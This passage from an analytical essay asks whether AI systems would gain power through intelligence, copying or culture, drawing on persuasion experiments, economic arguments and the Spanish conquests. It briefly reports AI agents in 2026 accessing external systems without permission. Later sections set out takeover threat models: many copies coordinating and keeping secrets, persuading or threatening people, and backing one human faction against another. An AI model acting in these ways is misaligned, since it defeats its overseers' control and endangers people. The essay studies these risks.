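| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, had spent about eight hours researching them and could win up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI system that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Even so, none of the 275 human persuaders in these two experiments was clearly better than AI. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

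In another experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers increased it by 7 pence, although the canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years.

AI's advantage came mainly from speed and volume. AI systems wrote almost 300 words per message and replied in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made AI write short messages at human speed, it and the coached debaters did equally well. Matching world champions at their own pace is still a remarkable ability. A persuader's success depended closely on how many factual claims the messages contained, and less closely on how many of those claims were true.

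Much of the influence did not last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later and found that AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had disappeared, leaving AI ahead by only 1.5 points. A follow-up of the donation experiment after about four and a half months found no remaining effect from AI or human persuaders. The participants had also agreed to take part and were paid, whereas a campaign has to get people's attention before it can persuade them. A small effect could still decide a close election if it reached enough voters shortly before they voted.

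This influence would mostly belong to whoever runs the system, such as a campaign, a company or a government. AI systems have also acted in ways nobody asked for, and in 2026 some AI agents accessed external computer systems without permission.

An AI system can act directly on a conversation or a computer system, through text or code, and learn within seconds whether an attempt has worked. This helps to explain these results, because the system does not have to wait for a reviewer, a factory or a cell culture. Under these conditions, greater ability seems to bring greater influence quickly, as we would expect on the innate view.

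### Lasting limits or delays

Someone who thinks technological power follows innate intelligence can argue that the other gaps between AI's ability and its effect are only delays. Companies spent heavily on computers from the 1970s to the 1990s, but productivity rose only where they also reorganised their work and trained people in new skills. One research team sees the same pattern in its own results, estimating that developers produced about 1.5 times as much after three months of using AI and twice as much after nine. Kremer's model also implies a delay between greater inventiveness and better technology.

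The evidence for a delay is incomplete. Three much better AI models came out while He and colleagues were collecting data, so part of the growing gain may have come from the models rather than from practice. The researchers tried to separate the two but could not, because they found as large an apparent jump in a month with no new model as in the months after real releases.

Some limits would remain however able the systems became. Cells take time to divide, and a clinical trial that looks for effects after five years takes at least five years. Better judgement can reduce the number of experiments, but not the length of each one. Other limits depend on what people decide. Human review slows programming only as long as a company requires it, and the company that He and colleagues studied had already dropped much of it.

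By Amdahl's law, if AI does half of a job ten times as fast, the whole job is done 1.8 times as fast. If it does 90 per cent of the job ten times as fast, the whole job is done 5.3 times as fast, and at 99 per cent, about nine times as fast. Small gains in overall speed today could therefore be followed by much larger ones as AI does more of the job, even if it does each task no faster than now. A company could get part of this increase by removing human checks, but its output would then rise before anyone knew whether the work was sound.

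Even if most of the gaps are delays, they are very short compared with those in human history. People with brains of modern size lived for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone farmed, while the developers in He's study took ten months to double their output. On the cultural view, the delay was so short because the company already had computers, customers, a large body of code and people who knew how to use all of it. A defender of the innate view can reply that the company had all of these for years, and that output doubled only when more capable machines arrived.

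## Whether machines would share the limits on human power

Franklin's crews could not bring enough cultural knowledge with them or invent the rest in time. A machine might have neither problem, since it can hold more of the written record than any person can, and its owners can copy the machine. Much of the dispute about machines is therefore over which limits on human power would apply to any intelligent system.

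### Intelligence without culture

In his 2016 paper, Levy accepts that machines may become much more intelligent than people this century, but doubts that this alone would give them control over people's fate. He thinks people became powerful mainly through cumulative culture, which a more intelligent machine would still lack. He concedes that such a machine might outcompete people in some other way, just as people outcompete birds without being able to fly. He claims only that we should distrust the feeling that a more intelligent machine must be more powerful, because it comes from a mistaken idea of how people became powerful.

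Levy also considers whether machines might not need culture. People benefit from thinking in groups partly because each person is biased. A scientist looks for evidence that supports her own hypothesis and a rival looks for evidence against it, so together they test it better than either would alone. Engineers might build a machine without this bias, which could test its ideas fairly by itself. But Levy suspects that the bias is useful, because people committed to a view may discover more by defending it than a neutral judge would.

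He adds that no amount of computing power removes the need for mental shortcuts. Someone choosing a restaurant could consider the price, the weather, the distance to their next appointment and many other things, and has to stop considering them at some point. But a faster machine can consider more before it stops, so the need for shortcuts reduces its advantage without eliminating it.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in the United States today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob benefits from many other people's discoveries, and from banks, the internet and other systems that help strangers work together. Grace concludes that human-level intelligence by itself achieves almost nothing.

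Grace's comparison shows how much culture adds to an ordinary mind, but little about what intelligence adds to culture, because Alice never gets to use Bob's library. Developers train language models on much of what people have written, so the models start with much of Bob's inheritance. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) describes them mainly as a way for people to use information that others have accumulated. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating. If so, she writes, the mistake about where human power comes from may make little difference to the danger.

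Levy thinks a machine with all of today's culture and greater intelligence would surpass people if the world stopped changing. But AI would probably make the world change faster, and a fixed stock of knowledge would soon be out of date. Machines would therefore have to keep accumulating culture of their own. He sees nothing to prevent this and thinks they might do it faster than people. His doubts about intelligence without culture therefore apply mostly to machines that rely on processing power alone, as AlphaGo Zero did and the leading systems of 2026 do not.

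### Copying instead of teaching

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth accepts the cultural explanation of human power for the sake of argument but draws the opposite conclusion from it. If people surpassed other animals because they can pass on knowledge, he argues, AI should have an even larger advantage, because it can pass on knowledge far better. Teachers find it very hard to bring a student up to the level of an exceptional expert, while a company can copy an exceptional AI system.

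Suppose a master watchmaker takes ten years to train one apprentice to her own level, and every master then does the same. After a century there are 1,024 masters, if nobody dies and no skill is lost. A company could make 1,024 copies of an AI system in a day if it had enough computers to run them. Wentworth adds that two AI systems might be able to merge what they know. Merging would be harder than copying, but probably much easier than two people explaining everything they know to each other.

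His argument is strong for knowledge that a system has when its owners copy it, but weaker for what the copies learn later. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) point out in *AI as social technology* that companies rarely update the most advanced language models because training them is so expensive. If one copy discovers something between updates, it generally has to write it down for the others to read, much as a person would. The copies read very quickly, so this slows them less than it slows people.

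Copying an AI system also preserves its mistakes. Every copy starts with the same blind spots, whereas a human apprentice may notice an error that the master missed.

### What nobody wrote down

Even a machine that had read everything would lack some of human culture. In an endnote, Levy suggests that some know-how may be impossible to put into statements, in which case a machine would need a suitable body to acquire it. Grace adds that people inherit not only habits and customs but also objects that contain other people's work. A factory's owner benefits from what its builders knew, even if the owner can't explain it and nobody has put it on the internet.

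In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded using published descriptions alone, and the ones that did succeed had been in contact with people who had already built one.

Sometimes a process depends on something that even the experts who run it don't know about. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads, around 1989. When engineers tried to make it again in the 2000s, the new material did not work properly. They eventually found that the original process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, which modern purification removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they couldn't write it down or teach it.

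Shalizi (2025) argues that culture always passes between minds through something outside them, such as speech, diagrams, models or the example of someone at work. If he is right, a machine that could watch, listen and practise should be able to learn whatever an apprentice can. Fogbank would still have been a problem, because nobody knew the crucial fact and only experiments could reveal it.

The main gap is therefore in physical work, where machines need either robots or people. This gap could close quickly once robots become good enough, because even if one robot took a long time to learn an unwritten skill, its owners could then copy the skill to others of the same design. Until then, an AI system would depend on people to run the power stations and chip factories that keep it working.

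### One mind and a hundred thousand people

Grace thinks one person adds almost nothing to the world's technology, so a machine twice as clever as a person would also add very little. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, worked on it. In Grace's view, people often confuse what a person can do with what a society can do, and so expect that a machine slightly cleverer than a person would soon have slightly better technology than humanity.

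She mentions an exception for problems that adding more people may not help solve. If several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine but nobody can solve one of difficulty ten, the first machine to solve a problem of difficulty ten surpasses the best mathematician and all of humanity at the same moment. The unit-distance result of May 2026 may be an example, since many specialists had failed to settle that question. Building a weapon or a factory is different because it involves many tasks, most of which are not especially hard.

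Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, had already described a way round the problem in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He argued that AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat humanity by weight of numbers. Training a system takes far more computation than running it, so whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. The calculation is

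number of copies = *C*/(*r* × *t*)

where *C* is the computation used in training, *r* is what one copy uses per second, and *t* is the number of seconds in a year, about 3.15 × 10⁷. If *C* is 10³⁰ operations and *r* is 10¹⁴ operations per second, the answer is about 320 million copies.

The number of copies depends heavily on the assumptions. If training took a thousand times less computation and running each copy took ten times more, there would be only 32,000 copies. But even that many could do more work than 100,000 people. If 100,000 people each work 2,000 hours a year, they work 200 million hours. A copy that never rests runs for 8,760 hours a year, so about 23,000 copies thinking at human speed could match them.

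However, thinking was only a small part of the Manhattan Project. Most of its workers built and ran the huge plants that produced uranium and plutonium, which took roughly nine tenths of the money. Copies of a mind can't do that physical work. But the project built several types of plant partly because nobody knew which would work best, so better thinking might still have saved a good deal of money.

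The copies would also have to work together against people. Grace points out that AI systems would spend much of their thinking on the tasks people gave them, and only the thinking they spent on gaining power would count towards a takeover. Copies of one system might share goals more closely than any group of human conspirators, which would help them keep a secret. But their similarity also helps the developers, who can learn about all the copies by testing one.

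Grace accepts that numbers could be decisive. She thinks that AI systems with slightly more total ability than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but that systems equal to a million human civilisations probably could. She and Karnofsky disagree mainly about how soon AI's total ability would become very large. She thinks AI might provide only a tiny share of the world's thinking for decades, while he calculates that there could be an enormous number of copies from the start.

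### Rights, money and permission

People's power today depends greatly on whether others employ them, pay them, listen to them or elect them. Grace argues that the same would be true of AI systems, and that people may choose to give them very little power. A system that can't own property or vote is at a disadvantage in trade and politics. If its owners sell its work, they receive the money and everyone else can use the results. Like a household today, such a system would have no reason to build up a private stock of better technology.

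People would also have their own AI tools. In Grace's example, an AI agent that made art would be much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist using AI in late 2022. One of her readers objected that if the machine is better than the person, two machines will do better than a person and a machine. This is likely in fast work, where waiting for a person wastes time. For a large and infrequent decision, such as whether to build a factory, the wait matters little and the person may have good reasons not to trust the machine.

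In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor similarly distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is its ability to change the world around it. They too attribute human power to knowledge and tools, observing that modern people can alter the planet's climate although they hardly differ biologically from their distant ancestors. They conclude that people can let AI systems become more capable without letting them become more powerful.

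They also divide technological change into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, a better language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool. A test score measures only the invention. In slides on the World Bank's website, Narayanan points out that lawyers don't spend all day answering bar exam questions.

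In a 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. They argue that many limits on a system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. However much an AI system improved itself, its owners would still need a regulator's approval to sell a new drug. Institutions can also be very slow to change. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

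The guide also mentions a 2021 forecast about AI up to 2026 by Daniel Kokotajlo, later a researcher at OpenAI. Narayanan and Kapoor found his technical predictions "eerily accurate", but most of his predictions about AI's effects on society got even the direction wrong, as he has acknowledged. This suggests that AI's capabilities are a poor predictor of its social effects, although one forecaster's record is not much evidence.

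Narayanan and Kapoor think that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system and that they should, so their view is partly advice. People who impose a limit can also remove it, and competition gives them a reason to. The software company that He and colleagues studied had dropped much of its human review within a year. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor conclude too easily from AI's gradual effects that it resembles earlier technologies, since those effects may be gradual only at first. A slow start is consistent with both views, but anyone who expects the pace to change later has to explain what would change it. The best candidates are large numbers of AI copies and capable robots.

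Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions, that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg's donation experiment, in which AI outdid professional canvassers, counts slightly against the second prediction. But the sums were tiny, and many donors would not consider giving to charity to be against their interests.

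### Large models as a social technology

Farrell and Shalizi go further and reject the idea that large models are agents in the making. They compare them with markets and bureaucracies, which also process more information than any person could. The price of copper, for example, reduces everything that affects its supply and demand to one number, so a builder can respond to a strike at a mine without having heard of it. Government statistics do something similar for officials. Farrell and Shalizi call such simplified summaries "coarse-grainings" and think a language model is a coarse-graining of an enormous amount of text. In their view, someone who seems to be talking to a machine is drawing on the work of all the people who wrote that text.

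On this view, we should ask whose power AI increases, rather than whether AI will seize power for itself. Bureaucracies have greatly increased the power of some people over others without having intentions of their own. Farrell and Shalizi also point out that training statistical models to do well in common situations makes them worse in rare ones. A model's output may give no sign that a situation is new. That would be a serious handicap in a struggle for power, where opponents try to create unexpected situations.

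However, a system that learned everything from people can still pursue goals, and the source of its knowledge does not determine how it will use that knowledge. Companies now build agents from language models and give them tasks that take many steps.

Corporations, an older social technology, are not entirely reassuring either. Grace points out that the usual argument for an AI takeover would also apply to them. Their goals differ from most people's and they can do things far beyond any individual, yet people have more or less kept them under control. The East India Company is a difficult case for her argument. It began as a group of London merchants, and by 1803 it ruled much of India with an army of about 200,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's. Most of its soldiers were Indian, and Indian bankers had lent it money. Its directors did not have to be cleverer than the people they ruled,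 because they could pay some of those people to fight others. Rights and resources matter, as Grace argues, but an organisation that starts with few can gain more.

### Soares's answers to Grace

Soares replied briefly on Twitter to the doubts in Grace's post about whether AI could overpower people. He said that ribosomes, the parts of living cells that build proteins by following genetic instructions, show that some enormous powers depend only on thinking. He did not explain further, but he seems to mean that nature already contains tiny machines that can build other machines, and that people can't do the same mainly because they don't know how. An AI system that did know might order DNA from a laboratory supplier and start building, without legal rights or an army.

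Ribosomes prove that such machines are possible, but not that people could design them by thinking alone. Evolution produced ribosomes through trial and error on a vast scale. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes accurately, was trained on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century. A more capable system might need much less data, though nobody knows how much less. If it needed hardly any, most of the limits Grace describes would not slow it down.

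Grace's comparison with corporations did not persuade Soares either. He replied that people can't be combined into something superintelligent, and that if they could, it would be very important to give the result good goals. A 1999 chess match provides some support for his view. More than 50,000 people, with help from several strong young players, voted on each move against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov won after a long and difficult game, so the crowd's numbers did not quite make up for his greater ability. But many projects are easier than chess to divide into parts, and no individual could have built the atomic bomb.

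### The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru

In a 2020 essay, Kokotajlo used historical conquests to argue that an AI system with only a small share of the world's resources might take over, given a modest advantage in technology and cunning. He argued that Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean had each conquered a great deal with very few men. Their technology was better than their opponents', but this was before the industrial revolution and the difference was not enormous.

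Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. Within months he was living in Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, and holding its ruler, Moctezuma, prisoner. In 1532 Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca, although Atahualpa had an army of tens of thousands nearby.

Disease helped both men, though it does not explain everything they achieved. Smallpox had not yet reached central Mexico when Cortés took Moctezuma prisoner. But in June 1520 the people of Tenochtitlan drove the Spaniards out and killed hundreds of them. Smallpox then spread through the city and killed many of its defenders, including the new ruler, before Cortés captured it in August 1521. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor a few years before Pizarro arrived, and Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his brother.

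Local allies were at least as important. Cortés besieged Tenochtitlan with about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other cities, who had their own reasons to want the Aztecs defeated. Pizarro also gained the support of peoples the Incas had conquered. Even so, some Incas held out in the mountains until 1572. The conquests are more accurately described as Spaniards tipping the balance in existing conflicts than as a few hundred men conquering millions.

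Kokotajlo can fairly reply that finding allies was one of the Spaniards' skills, and that a persuasive AI system could also exploit conflicts between people. A country or company that was losing to a rival might willingly give an AI system more money and freedom, as Tlaxcala supported Cortés.

The Portuguese are better evidence for his view because epidemics did not weaken their opponents. Albuquerque took Goa in 1510 and then Malacca, one of the richest ports in Asia, in 1511 with little more than 1,000 men. But local people helped him at Goa, he failed to take Aden in 1513, and the Portuguese mostly held ports and sea routes rather than large territories.

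These examples are also a selection of successes, just as the examples of stranded explorers are a selection of failures. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland from the coast of Florida with much the same weapons as Cortés, and four of them survived. A fair estimate of how often small forces win has to include expeditions like his.

The conquests do not support the innate view, since there is no good reason to think the Spaniards were more intelligent than the people they defeated. The Spaniards had ships, steel, horses and better information. Pizarro could follow Cortés's example and seize the ruler, while Atahualpa had probably never heard what had happened in Mexico. A group with a better stock of culture can therefore gain power over others very quickly, even if its members are no more intelligent.

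That makes the conquests a warning about AI systems that people might otherwise dismiss as no cleverer than themselves. But the Spaniards' culture had developed separately because an ocean had divided them from the Americas for thousands of years. AI systems learn from the same culture as everyone else, and people can usually see and use what the systems produce. An advantage like Pizarro's would require AI systems, or the people who control them, to keep important discoveries secret.

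### Whether machines would need people's ideas

Levy is optimistic even about machines that have a culture of their own. Groups reason better when their members disagree, and like-minded groups tend to become more extreme. He argues that intelligent machines would therefore value human diversity, and would want people to live well enough to keep asking questions and finding answers. He accepts that machines might try to simulate this diversity, but thinks relying on real people may be more efficient.

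Machines currently seem to lack diversity. Elliot Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that, on one set of tests, when two language models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. This is unsurprising, since the models learned from much of the same text.

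A standard formula shows how much similar mistakes matter. Suppose *N* machines each estimate some quantity. Each machine's error has a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared error, if the estimates are right on average), and the correlation between any two machines' errors is ρ. The variance of their average estimate is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*

If ρ is 0.5, a million machines have a variance of 0.5, which is no better than two machines whose errors are unrelated. A person who makes different mistakes could then be valuable, but only if that person is not too far behind. The table shows the effect of adding one person's estimate, weighted as well as possible:

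| Person's typical error, compared with one machine's | Reduction in the group's variance, per cent |
|---|---|
| The same | 33 |
| Three times as large | 5 |
| Ten times as large | 0.5 |

A large group of people would add more than one person, though people's mistakes are correlated too. Levy recognises part of this problem, saying that people will be more useful to machines if they don't fall too far behind. He expects people to keep up by adopting what the machines invent. Professional Go players improved this way after 2016, but they could study the programs' games. People couldn't learn this way from machines that didn't share their discoveries.

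Designers, or the machines themselves, could also create diversity among machines by training separate groups on different data, having them argue for opposing views, or letting them develop apart before they exchange ideas. AlphaGo Zero's new moves, for example, came entirely from play against itself. If such methods reduced ρ from 0.5 to 0.01, a very large group of machines would be as accurate as 100 independent ones. Adding a person as accurate as a single machine would then reduce the group's variance by only about 1 per cent. Levy's argument may therefore hold for the next few generations of AI systems but fail for later ones, when people would most need it to be true.

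Even if machines needed human ideas, they might not treat people well. They might need only a few thousand people, or only human records. Powerful groups have also destroyed knowledge they could have used. In 1562 the Spanish friar Diego de Landa burned dozens of Maya books in Yucatán because he thought they contained the devil's lies. He also wrote an account of Maya life and writing, which later helped scholars read the script. Only four Maya books are known to survive.

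### How a takeover might happen

If Soares is right about how much thinking alone can achieve, a takeover could happen quickly and with little warning. A single system could design a technology that nobody else understood, and the system's lack of money or legal rights would hardly matter. People would have to make sure the system's goals were safe before building it, because they probably could not correct a mistake afterwards.

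On Grace's account, AI systems would gain power slowly and mostly through the economy. Their owners would become more powerful first, and the systems later, as people gave them rights or came to depend on their decisions. People would have time to notice and respond, but might not, because each step would be profitable for someone. Such a slow change could also leave a few people with great power over everyone else, even if AI never escaped their control.

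Wentworth and Karnofsky's arguments suggest a third possibility, that the danger begins when AI systems are only about as capable as people. Many copies could do in months what would take a human organisation years, at least in work that needs no experiments or construction. Their owners could reduce this risk by limiting how many copies run at once and what they can tell one another. Copies that never communicate could still do useful work. But a large group that had worked together freely for a long time might be as hard for people to control as a single superintelligence.

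Machines that still needed people for physical work would have a strong reason not to kill them all. They would be more likely to hire, persuade or threaten people, and to support one human group against another, as Cortés did. For a long time, a takeover might look like an ordinary struggle between countries or companies. Once robots could run power stations and chip factories without human help, the machines would no longer have that reason to keep people alive.

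Access to the right equipment could also make a much less capable system dangerous. Levy notes that machines could control people's fate without being more intelligent than people, and asks readers to imagine a toddler with that control. A government that gave a mediocre AI system control of its nuclear weapons would create a similar danger.
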